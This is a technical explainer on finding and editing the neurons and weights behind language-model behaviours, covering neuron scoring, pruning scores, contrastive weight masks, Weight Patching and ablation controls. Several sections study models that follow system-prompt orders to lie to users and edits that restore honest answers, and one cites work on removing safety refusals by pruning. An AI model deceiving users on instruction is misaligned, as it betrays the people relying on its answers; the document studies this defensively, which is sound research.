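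The two sets of prompts do not have to be matched pairs. For most tasks, Herring and colleagues used only eight prompts of each kind. With the variance and correlation assumed earlier, the standard error is 0.5 for eight unrelated prompts of each kind, compared with 0.16 for eight matched pairs.

When the method was applied to refusals, silencing the neurons it selected changed the behaviour of instruction-tuned models. It did not change the behaviour of base models, which have only learned to continue text, even though some of their neurons responded just as differently to the paired requests.

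### Why the top neurons lie in the last layers

For three tasks, Herring and colleagues also report how many of the 200 highest-scoring neurons lie in the last three layers:

| | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 87% | 58% |
| Capital cities | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| If neurons were spread evenly | 19% | 8% |

These tasks have little in common, yet their neurons are concentrated in the same few layers. The pattern was similar in the base models, even though the base and instruction-tuned versions of the Llama model shared only 17 to 39 of their 200 neurons, depending on the task. Herring and colleagues conclude that models in general distinguish between kinds of content in their late layers. But the method could also produce this pattern, since the pattern stays the same when the task and most of the neurons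 change.

Using raw differences is one possible cause. The residual stream vector usually grows longer as layers add to it, and each layer rescales it before reading it, so the same addition has less effect in a late layer than in an early one. A late neuron must therefore add a longer vector to have the same effect, and a larger activation is one way to do that. If late neurons do have larger activations, ranking all layers together by raw difference would favour them whatever the task. Herring and colleagues do not report activation sizes by layer, so their data do not show whether this happened.

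Another possible cause is the last token, where the late layers prepare the next word. Arora and colleagues' results on agreement suggest this matters a good deal. They scored neurons at every token with integrated gradients, which do not depend on the unit of activation. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", they list about 80 high-scoring neurons at the last token. More than half of these lie in the last three of the model's 32 layers. About four fifths lie in the last quarter, not far below the 87.5% that Herring and colleagues report for agreement in the last quarter of the Llama model. At "secretaries" and the word after it, none of the listed neurons lies in the last six layers.

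The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models, prompts and cut-offs. Still, it suggests that much of the concentration would remain with a better score, if the researcher looks only at the last token. A direct test would rank one model's neurons at one token by both raw differences and gradients.

Normalising within layers would correct for larger activations but not for the choice of token. Suppose differences are typically about 0.1 in layer 3 and about 1.0 in layer 15. A neuron in layer 3 with a difference of 0.6 is then six times the typical value for its layer, and a neuron in layer 15 with a difference of 3.0 is three times. Normalising would therefore rank the layer 3 neuron above the layer 15 neuron, even though its raw difference is smaller.

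If a whole layer responds strongly to the behaviour, dividing by that layer's typical difference hides its strong response. Dividing by the typical size of the layer's activations on unrelated text avoids this problem. Taking an equal number of neurons from each layer is simpler still, but it fixes the distribution over layers in advance, so the researcher can't report that distribution as a finding. Any of these corrections will also bring in more neurons from early layers, many of which respond to particular words, such as the verb that differs between the two prompts.

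### How few neurons can be enough

In January 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the selection on 40 held-out pairs. The output *m* was the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "has" and "have". To test a set of neurons, they left it alone and fixed all other neurons at their average activations. They then computed

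faithfulness = (*m* with only the set working − *m* with no neuron working) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with no neuron working)

If the gap is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 with every neuron fixed at its average, and 4.6 with only the set working, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1.0)/(5.0 − 1.0) = 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the set and leaving all the other neurons working. The same fraction should then be close to 0. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures.

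The model has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is a very small share. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so one neuron active at three tokens counts as three of the 200. Their count leaves out the attention blocks, which have to carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of those coordinates as neurons to get the same result, probably because Swish and the gate act on each neuron separately, whereas nothing in the architecture singles out the output coordinates.

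Agreement is an unusually simple behaviour because it depends on one grammatical feature in sentences built from a template. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model for a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence that the 23 neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but it is little evidence of what the other 234 do.

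### The dispute over neurons as units

A mask of neurons is easier to interpret if each neuron has a specific function. For several years most researchers doubted that neurons had one, because many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In one image model, the same neuron fired for pictures of cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Because the directions overlap, the features interfere with one another, but a network can tolerate that if they rarely occur together. A request that brings in the second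 feature changes both neurons, and silencing either neuron affects other features too. In a large model, a contrast on one feature would produce small differences in many neurons, and a mask of the top 0.1% would miss most of the feature while including neurons that serve others. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however, because they can arise in at least three other ways, described in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

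Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On grammatical agreement, Arora and colleagues found neurons as efficient as these features. Using neurons also avoids training a second network and the error its approximation introduces.

In autumn 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, which can have different roles. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He notes that the share depends on how many weak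 activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also influence the output most.

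The sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far it generalises by measuring what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched the part of the MLP block that runs on every token, so their 7.8% covers only the neurons in the experts that the model selected.

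These counts are consistent with the 100 neurons for agreement, because preserving every prediction on ordinary text takes many more neurons than preserving one choice between two verbs. A model can therefore be sparse for a single behaviour even though its processing of a whole token involves too many neurons to read one by one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add when they fire instead of what makes them fire. Working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when a text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns the writer of John's Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only if judged by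 what makes it fire. The finding doesn't rule out a neuron adding unrelated concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which is a problem for very small masks.

There is now also a theoretical argument for studying individual neurons. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs the compression more than MLP neurons do. In the small Qwen model, the stream has 1,536 coordinates to carry the output of 250,880 neurons. On this view, neurons may be good units of analysis even though the stream's coordinates are poor ones.

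In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, and these did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The 2026 results make it reasonable to score neurons and give the most reason to trust strong activations. They also show a weakness of the mean difference. If a neuron's activation is +2 on half of the target requests and −2 on the other half, the mean is zero. When positive and negative activations have different functions, it is safer to score them separately.

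### Token position and cut-off

For a function call, the last token of the prompt is the natural place to compare activations, because the model predicts the first token of its response there. But much of the relevant computation may happen at earlier tokens. In the agreement sentences, neurons in the middle layers detect at "secretaries" that the subject is plural, and neurons in late layers then help to produce "have" at the last token. A researcher who compared activations only at the last token would find the neurons that favour a verb form but miss those that detect the plural subject.

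Scoring neurons at the changed word, such as "save" or "explore", has the opposite problem. Many differences there will concern the meaning of the verb, since the model has not yet read the rest of the request. Averaging over a 200-token prompt reduces a difference of 5 at a single token to 0.025. Taking the largest difference at any token preserves it, but noise at any of the 200 tokens can then produce a high score. It is usually better to keep a separate score for each neuron at a few chosen tokens. An intervention should then change the neuron only at the tokens where it scored highly, because it may have a different function at the others.

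The cut-off is harder to justify. Herring and colleagues chose 0.1% because it reliably produced effects in every model size they tested. It gives about 250 neurons in the small Qwen model and 459 in Llama 3.1 8B, but there is no reason a behaviour should need more neurons just because the model has more. A fixed percentage also selects the same number of neurons even when none respond to the behaviour.

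Another way to choose the cut-off is to increase the number of neurons step by step and see when the effect of an intervention levels off. The researcher should do this on the discovery pairs, because the held-out pairs would no longer provide an independent test if they were used to choose the cut-off. The held-out test should also include a comparison with random sets of the same number of neurons.

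Shuffling the labels shows how many neurons would pass a cut-off by chance. The researcher swaps the target request and the counterpart in a random half of the pairs, recomputes all the scores, and repeats this many times. If 400 neurons pass with the correct labels and an average of 20 pass after shuffling, about 5% of the 400 are probably false positives.

Shuffling needs enough pairs to be informative. With eight pairs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the labels. Reversing every label changes only the sign of the mean difference, which leaves 128 distinct cases. A neuron whose responses are only noise therefore has a 1 in 128 chance of getting its highest possible score with the correct labels. Among 250,880 such neurons, about 1,960 would get theirs this way, nearly eight times the number in the top 0.1%. With 20 pairs, the expected number is less than one.

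## Scoring individual weights

A neuron's score covers all of its weights together, 4,608 of them in the small Qwen model. Scoring weights one by one could locate a behaviour more precisely, and it also works for the attention blocks, which have weight matrices but no neurons. The methods grew out of a technique for making models smaller.

### What the Wanda score measures

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda (from "weights and activations"), a method for choosing those weights.

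A weight matrix *W* turns an input vector into an output vector. The weight *W*ᵢⱼ, in row *i* and column *j*, multiplies the *j*th number of the input and adds the result to the *i*th number of the output. Each input number, or input channel, therefore has its own column of weights. The Wanda score of a weight is

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

where ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the channel's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens. A channel with the values 3 and 4 on two tokens has a norm of 5.

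Deleting the weight changes output *i* at every token by *W*ᵢⱼ times the channel's value there. If nothing else changes, the score is exactly the size of this change over all tokens. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on a channel with norm 2 scores 2, so deleting the larger weight changes the output less. Such cases are common because a few channels in large models carry values about 100 times the typical size.

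Sun and colleagues computed the norms on 128 passages of web text and deleted the lower-scoring half of the weights in each row. LLaMA-65B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 66.97% to 66.67%. The smaller LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 59.99% to 54.21%. It fell to 46.94% when they chose which weights to delete by size alone.

One way to look for the weights behind a behaviour is to select those at the top of this ranking instead of the bottom. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Math Neurosurgery*, using school maths problems and five models with one to eight billion parameters. Zeroing the top-scoring weights destroyed the models' ability to do maths, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. Solving a maths problem written in English requires the weights that process English, and channels with very large values give their weights high scores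 on any text. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish weights that matter only for maths from those that also matter for other tasks.

### Set difference and its two cut-offs

The obvious remedy is to rank the weights again on other prompts and exclude any weight that is near the top of both rankings. If *A* is the set of top weights on the target requests and *B* the set of top weights on the counterparts, the mask consists of the weights in *A* that are not in *B*. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already used this rule in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, with a separate cut-off for each list, to distinguish the weights behind refusals from those behind general ability.

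Christ and colleagues compared maths problems with questions on reading or general knowledge. Zeroing the weights in the resulting mask still destroyed the models' ability to do maths, but harmed other abilities only about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mask contained 1.5–1.8% of all weights. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, improved scores on the maths problems by 4–17%. These results are somewhat flattering because the team tried eight cut-offs between 0.01% and 15% and reported the best one.

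In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced the two datasets with short contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scaled up the selected weights. The edited models rose by up to 14 percentile points, relative to human scores, on a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. But their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.13 points on average.

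To prevent this loss, the team added 20 MMLU questions to the second list, which removed about half of the mask. Accuracy then fell by another 0.71 points. Schapiro and colleagues take this as evidence that creative thinking and factual knowledge share weights that cannot be separated, although they leave open whether the result is due to the Wanda score. The score seems to be part of the problem, because if it had identified the weights that knowledge questions depend on, sparing them should have reduced the damage.

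The rule also discards much of what the scores contain, because a list records only whether a weight passed the cut-off. The following four weights are invented, and a weight needs a score of at least 10 to enter either list:

| Weight | Size | Channel norm, target request | Channel norm, counterpart | Score, target request | Score, counterpart | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
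| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 12 | No |
| C | 1.5 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | No |
| D | 2 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 10.1 | 9.9 | Yes |

Weights A, B and C belong to the same channel, which is three times as active on the target request. B transmits the largest difference of the three, but the rule excludes it because it is on both lists. C narrowly misses the first list. D's channel is almost equally active on both requests, but D enters the mask because its two scores happen to fall on either side of the cut-off. For a channel with norms of 6 and 2, only weights between 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and 10/2 = 5 can enter the mask.

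### The graded contrast

In October 2026, *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* replaced the two lists with a single score. The method first computes each channel's norm on every prompt separately. It then averages these norms over the target requests, which gives *p*ⱼ, and over the counterparts, which gives *q*ⱼ. The contrast of channel *j* is

*c*ⱼ = *v* × *p*ⱼ − (1 − *v*) × *q*ⱼ, with *v* = *r*/(1 + *r*)

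The number *r* sets how strict the comparison is. Because (1 − *v*)/*v* equals 1/*r*, dividing the formula by *v* gives

*c*ⱼ/*v* = *p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ/*r*

The contrast is therefore positive only if *p*ⱼ is more than 1/*r* times *q*ⱼ. In the main experiment *r* was 0.37, so a channel had to be more than 2.7 times as active on the target requests. With this *r*, *v* is 0.27. A channel with *p*ⱼ = 6 and *q*ⱼ = 2 has a contrast of 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 2 = 0.16. If *q*ⱼ is 3 instead, the contrast is 1.62 − 2.19 = −0.57.

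The score of a weight is its size times the contrast of its channel:

*s*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *c*ⱼ

In the table above, B now ranks first with a score of 0.96, followed by A (0.32), C (0.24) and D (−4.5). The method selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 + *α*. An *α* of −0.5 halves them, −1 sets them to zero, and −1.25 reduces them to a quarter of their size and reverses their sign.

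This score addresses two problems from the previous sections. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles both norms, so whether its contrast is positive doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Longer prompts can inflate the norms because they have more tokens to add up, but the high threshold gives some protection. The target requests had at most about 19 tokens and the counterparts about 12, which can raise the ratio of the norms by a factor of √(19/12), or about 1.26, far below the threshold of 2.7.

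The score can also miss relevant neurons. A norm ignores signs, so a neuron whose activation is +2 on one prompt and −2 on the other looks equally active on both. A neuron that suppresses the behaviour may be more active on the counterpart, which gives it a negative contrast and usually keeps it out of the mask.

The threshold limits how much the edit can disturb the counterparts. If the inputs to a matrix stay fixed, deleting a set of weights in row *i* changes that row's output by at most the sum of |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *p*ⱼ on the target requests, and at most the sum of |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *q*ⱼ on the counterparts. In a channel with a positive contrast, *q*ⱼ is less than *r* times *p*ⱼ, so if all the deleted weights belong to such channels, the second limit is less than 37% of the first.

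These are only upper limits, and the actual changes may be much smaller because contributions can cancel. An edit to an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers, which the calculation assumes are fixed. The calculation explains why the rule is sensible, but experiments are needed to check whether the edited model still works.

### Why the mask consists mostly of whole columns

The contrast is computed per channel, so every weight in a column has the same contrast. In the masks for honesty, 0.1–0.8% of the weights had a positive score, well below the 4% that the method selects. In any matrix where fewer than 4% of the weights have positive scores, the mask includes all the weights in the positive channels, large and small.

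Weight size then matters only for filling the remaining places. When the contrast is negative, the smallest weights have the highest scores because their scores are closest to zero. The weights that filled these places had a median size about 4% of the median for all weights.

In masks built for four models, every weight with a positive score was in a matrix that writes an attention or MLP block's output to the residual stream. Between 43% and 79% of these weights were in MLP blocks, where the input channels are the neurons' activations and each column of the matrix is a neuron's output vector *d*. Deleting a whole column is the same as silencing the neuron. A method that scores individual weights therefore mainly selects neurons, along with some coordinates of the attention heads' outputs.

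No weight in the matrices that read from the residual stream had a positive score. This is probably because each coordinate of the stream is the sum of many components' outputs, and such a sum seldom changes by a factor of 2.7 between two similar prompts.

### Honest answers under orders to lie

The main experiment tested whether an edit could stop models from following instructions to lie. The pairs used 25 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", each asked once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to lie. Building a mask requires no gradients or labelled answers and takes less than two minutes for a model with eight billion parameters.

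The researchers then tested five models on LIARS' BENCH, in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. An answer counted as honest if it agreed with what the unedited model said when asked plainly. This way, a model that simply didn't know a fact could not count as lying. AI Liar, a second test, attaches orders to lie to general-knowledge questions. The comparison included steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations of one layer, and a system prompt that asks for honesty. These are the published averages:

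| Method | Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH | Honest answers, AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.0% | 54.5% |
| Prompt asking for honesty | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Set difference | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Steering | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Graded contrast | 84.9% | 79.4% |

The published averages on LIARS' BENCH do not all cover the same models. The five rates listed for the graded contrast average 87.2%, not the published 84.9%. The published figure fits only if the smaller OLMo-2-1B replaces OLMo-2-7B, whereas the 76.6% for set difference fits with OLMo-2-7B. On the other four models, the graded contrast averages 90.9%, compared with 79.1% for set difference, 84.2% for steering and 65.5% with no change.

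The results for OLMo-2-7B conflict. In the main comparison, the edit scores 72.5% and the honesty prompt 69.1%, but in a separate test of model size, the edit scores 60.3% and the prompt 77.5%. The advantage over set difference is therefore well supported on four models but doubtful on OLMo-2-7B. Part of the lead over the other methods comes from choosing the wording of the pairs separately for each model.

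Grading errors may have made the edit look worse in comparison with steering and the honesty prompt. The language model that judged the unclear answers rated steering 25 points more honest than human raters did, and the honesty prompt 28 points more honest. It rated the edit 4 points less honest than they did, which is within the margin of error. The human check was small and deliberately included many disputed answers, so these figures can't be used to correct the scores precisely.

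### Which parts of the rule matter

The researchers rebuilt the mask in several ways and tested each version on LIARS' BENCH again, with a different judge:

| Weights changed | Honest answers |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Full mask, *r* = 0.37 | 85.0% |
| Only the positive-score weights | 85.0% |
| Only the near-zero weights | 65.1% |
| Full mask, *r* = 0.2 | 71.3% |
| Full mask, *r* = 0.6 | 79.5% |

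The positive-score weights account for the whole effect except on AI Liar, where they reached 77.1%, compared with 79.3% for the full mask. The near-zero weights that make up most of the mask have almost no effect, so its reported size of 4% overstates how many weights the behaviour involves.

In practice, *r* controls the size of the mask. At 0.2, a channel must be five times as active on the target requests, and the mask misses many useful channels. At 0.6, a ratio of 1.7 is enough, and the mask includes channels that are needed for other purposes, so only weaker edits pass the checks for general damage. (Where no edit passed, the average counts the model as unedited.) At *r* = 1, any channel that is more active on the target requests qualifies. Deleting the weights selected at this setting left Llama-3.1-8B honest on 4.4% of items and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts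 ordinary text, more than tenfold.

Scoring without any contrast can do far more damage. Ranking weights by their size times *p*ⱼ alone, or times *q*ⱼ alone, selected large weights and raised perplexity by a factor of 2 to 600,000. The Wanda ranking has the same weakness. The graded contrast avoids the channels responsible, since none of its positive-score weights lay in the 1% of channels most active on the truthful prompts.

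The standardised difference did poorly when applied to channel norms, averaging 66.3%. It had no threshold, so most channels scored above zero, and even weak edits failed the checks on two of the five models.

The researchers compared the graded contrast with set difference using the same prompts, editing strengths and checks. The graded contrast produced 13.6 points more honest answers, averaged over four models, and the two rules selected almost entirely different weights. Pooling all tokens into one norm, as Wanda does, gave results 1.7 points better on average than averaging the norms prompt by prompt, so that averaging does not explain the graded contrast's advantage.

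### How selective the edit is

A mask for lying should not reduce compliance with legitimate requests for false statements. The researchers tested this with 150 requests, such as writing a story in which a character asserts something false or playing a person who believes something false. The edit reduced compliance by 8 to 29 percentage points on four of the five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 96.7% of the requests before the edit and 68.0% after it. When it did not comply, it almost never refused and instead corrected the false claim, for example by having the character admit that the claim was wrong.

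The choice of target requests helps explain this. For that version of Llama's mask, the target requests asked for wrong answers "in this fictional scenario" or for a make-believe story, while the counterparts asked for the truth. The pairs therefore don't separate harmful lies from harmless fiction. Adding requests for legitimate falsehoods to the counterparts might help, since a channel that is active on both kinds of request would then have a lower contrast.

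The edit also made models worse at following harmless formatting instructions, by 6.2 points on average and by 12 points on Phi-4-mini. But it had almost no effect when honesty had drawbacks and the model was not told to lie. This suggests that the mask contains weights for obeying orders more than for deception.

A mask for a different behaviour supports this reading. The researchers built it from 25 questions about gender, paired with orders to give sexist or fair answers. Averaged over five models, editing the selected weights reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, while a prompt asking for fairness reduced them to 30.2%. Although none of the pairs involved lying, editing these weights also made Llama more honest. On LIARS' BENCH it gave 74.7% honest answers after the edit, compared with 37.9% before, and on AI Liar it gave 76.3%, compared with 27.8%.

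The mask built for lying did better by 16.1 and 13.2 points. The sexism mask therefore achieved roughly 70% of the lying mask's improvement on the first test and nearly 80% on the second. Much of what both masks remove seems to be a shared mechanism for following instructions to write things the model otherwise wouldn't. The result comes from a single model, but it shows that a mask can score well on its intended behaviour without being specific to it. Testing each mask on the other's behaviour takes little extra work and can reveal the overlap.

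### Comparing two models instead of two prompts

Some methods keep the prompt fixed and compare a base model with a version trained further to learn the behaviour, rather than comparing two prompts on the same weights as a request pair does. Local contrastive editing (2024) and *Weight Patching* (April 2026) both do this.

Weight Patching copies the weights of one component from the trained model into the base model and tests whether this moves the base model towards the new behaviour. It copies all three weight vectors for a neuron, and the query and output matrices for an attention head.

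To measure the effect on instruction-following, the researchers first averaged the difference between the trained model's residual stream with and without an instruction. This gives a direction that represents the instruction. They then computed how closely the stream in each model pointed in that direction:

effect = (similarity after copying − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model)

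If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.80 in the trained model and 0.26 after copying one neuron's weights, the effect is 0.06/0.60, or 10%.

Weights are copied because an active component may only be relaying a signal from an earlier component. Suppose the model is instructed to answer in capital letters. A neuron in layer 3 detects the instruction, and an attention head in layer 14 carries the signal to the last token. Suppose also that training changed the neuron's weights but not the head's.

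If training changes a neuron's weights so that it produces a new signal, a head that passes the signal on will be much more active in the trained model, even if its own weights haven't changed. Comparing activations will therefore give the head a high score. Activation patching will too, because copying the head's activation into the base model also copies the missing signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect because the base model already has the same ones, whereas copying the neuron's weights works because the neuron then produces the signal and the base model's own head passes it on.

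The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B when it had to write in capitals. Activation patching identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered considerably more. The heads seem to be necessary for the behaviour, but the computation that produces it seems to start elsewhere.

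The team also traced the signal back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supplied it. On average, Weight Patching had also identified 51% of these neurons for the capitals task, and 35% over six tasks. Some overlap is expected, because both procedures favour neurons whose weights changed a lot in training.

Copying neurons one at a time took about 25 hours for the model with three billion parameters and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient can give a much faster estimate, as it did for neuron scores. The estimate multiplies each weight's change in training by the gradient of the similarity with respect to that weight, then adds up the products for each neuron. This took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. The 1,000 neurons it ranked highest included 80% of the top 1,000 found by copying in the smaller model, but only 49% in the larger one.

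Comparing models misses any weights that training left unchanged, even if the behaviour cannot occur without them, because copying them from one model to the other has no effect. The method finds the changes that gave the model a behaviour, which may be a small part of what the model uses to carry it out. It also requires two models with the same architecture, whereas using a request pair requires only one model.

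A mask from request pairs can't separate sources from relays, and the masks for honesty probably contain both. In Falcon3-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the weights with positive scores were spread over all depths or lay mostly in later layers, but most of the edit's effect came from the first half of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B and two other models, editing only the first 13 to 16 of 28 to 32 layers produced 95% of the full improvement. Many late weights therefore scored highly because their channels responded to the instruction to lie, even though editing those weights added little.

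## Testing whether the selected weights produce the behaviour

A high score does not mean that a behaviour depends on a weight, as the late weights in the honesty masks show. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the selected neurons or weights and see what the model does. How much the test proves depends on what replaces the original values and on what the researcher compares the result with.

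### The test procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Run the unedited model on the held-out pairs and record how often the behaviour occurs on target requests and on counterparts.
2. Change the whole mask and run the same pairs again, at several strengths if the edit can be scaled.
3. Measure abilities that the edit should leave alone, such as general knowledge.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with control edits of the same size.

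Changing the weights in a mask one part at a time can hide their combined effect. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens when it reasons step by step. After Syed trained 1,398 of its weights to prevent this, the model finished its reasoning on about 342 of 500 maths problems, up from one or two. It finished about 60 with only the 888 edited weights in four particular columns, and about 65 with only the other 510.

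Strength matters for a similar reason. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit their small Qwen model so that its solutions to differential equations would look more like a set of reference answers. They measured the resemblance with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that counts how many short sequences of symbols two texts share. They then applied one of the agent's edits at different strengths:

| Strength | BLEU, second-order equations | Correct solutions |
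|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 40% |

The score jumps between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 because the model always writes the most probable token, so an edit has no visible effect until it makes a different token the most probable. A test at half strength would have missed most of the effect. At a strength of 1.5, BLEU is still above its original value, but the model has lost more than half of its correct solutions.

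A single measure of side effects can miss damage too. In another task, the agent removed as many neurons as it could while preserving the model's ability to rank seven emotion labels for a comment. In two of three runs, the model ranked the labels for new comments about as well as before. But when it wrote its own answer, the share of answers naming one of the seven emotions fell from 39% to 29% in one of these runs and to 2% in the other.

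New problems are also a stricter test than the problems that guided the search. Koltcov and colleagues allowed each edited model to lose at most 0.01 BLEU on any type of equation. Three of the agent's eight final versions broke this limit on one set of new problems, and two broke it on another. Every version that failed had met the limit during the search by less than one problem.

### Choosing the replacement value

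Ablating a neuron means replacing its value, and no replacement is neutral for every neuron. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage this can cause. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried, and only this kind of damage shows that the model needed that information. Spoofing happens when the new value gives later layers false information, either because it fits a different prompt or because it contradicts signals from the rest of the model.

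These three neurons are invented. The last three columns give the value each neuron would receive on the target request:

| Neuron | Target request | Counterpart | Zero | Mean of both | Partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

**Zero** is the only replacement here that affects neuron A, which the model may depend on even though it is equally active on both prompts. The neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities behaved like A. But A and C are never zero in normal use, so setting them to zero can disrupt later layers and make a neuron look important to the behaviour when the damage to the model is general.

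**The mean** leaves A unchanged, so A looks irrelevant. It sets B to 3, a value B doesn't take on either prompt. If a later neuron turns on only when B is at least 4, the ablation switches it off, but if the threshold is 2, the neuron stays on. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. If the mean were taken over target requests alone, B would stay at 6, and the behaviour would appear not to depend on B.

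**The partner's value** is copied from the other prompt in the pair. The model produces this value in nearly the same context, which limits spoofing and makes this the most direct test of what causes the two responses to differ. It can't reveal A, and it carries over everything else that differs between the two prompts, so any confound in the pairs also affects the test.

**An optimised constant** is Li and Janson's own proposal. They fix the component at the value that changes the model's output least:

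*a*\* = the *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output with the component fixed at *a*, original output)

Here *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, gradient descent improves the constant, starting from the mean. Zero, the mean and *a*\* all delete the same information, since a constant carries no information about the prompt. Any extra damage from zero or the mean must therefore come from spoofing.

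The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks on sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as the mean. Spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing. The ranking of components from zeroing had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from partner values, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimised constant. Li and Janson tested whole heads and blocks, so the figures for single neurons may differ.

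An optimised constant can make a component look less important than it is. When fitted on target requests alone, the best constant for B is close to 6, and holding B at that value does no harm. The researcher should therefore fit the constant on both kinds of prompt. With a large mask, thousands of fitted constants also amount to a small trained edit, which might restore part of what the ablation removed.

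For request pairs, using partner values is the best first choice. Zeroing is worth adding because only zeroing can reveal neurons like A, but its results mean little without good controls.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out if it has little effect |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | Any damage of this size to these layers would do the same |
| Low-scoring neurons | The score does not indicate which neurons matter |
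| Neurons selected for another task | The selected neurons are needed for most tasks |
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of this strength would do the same |
| A plain instruction in the prompt | The unedited model would do the same if asked |

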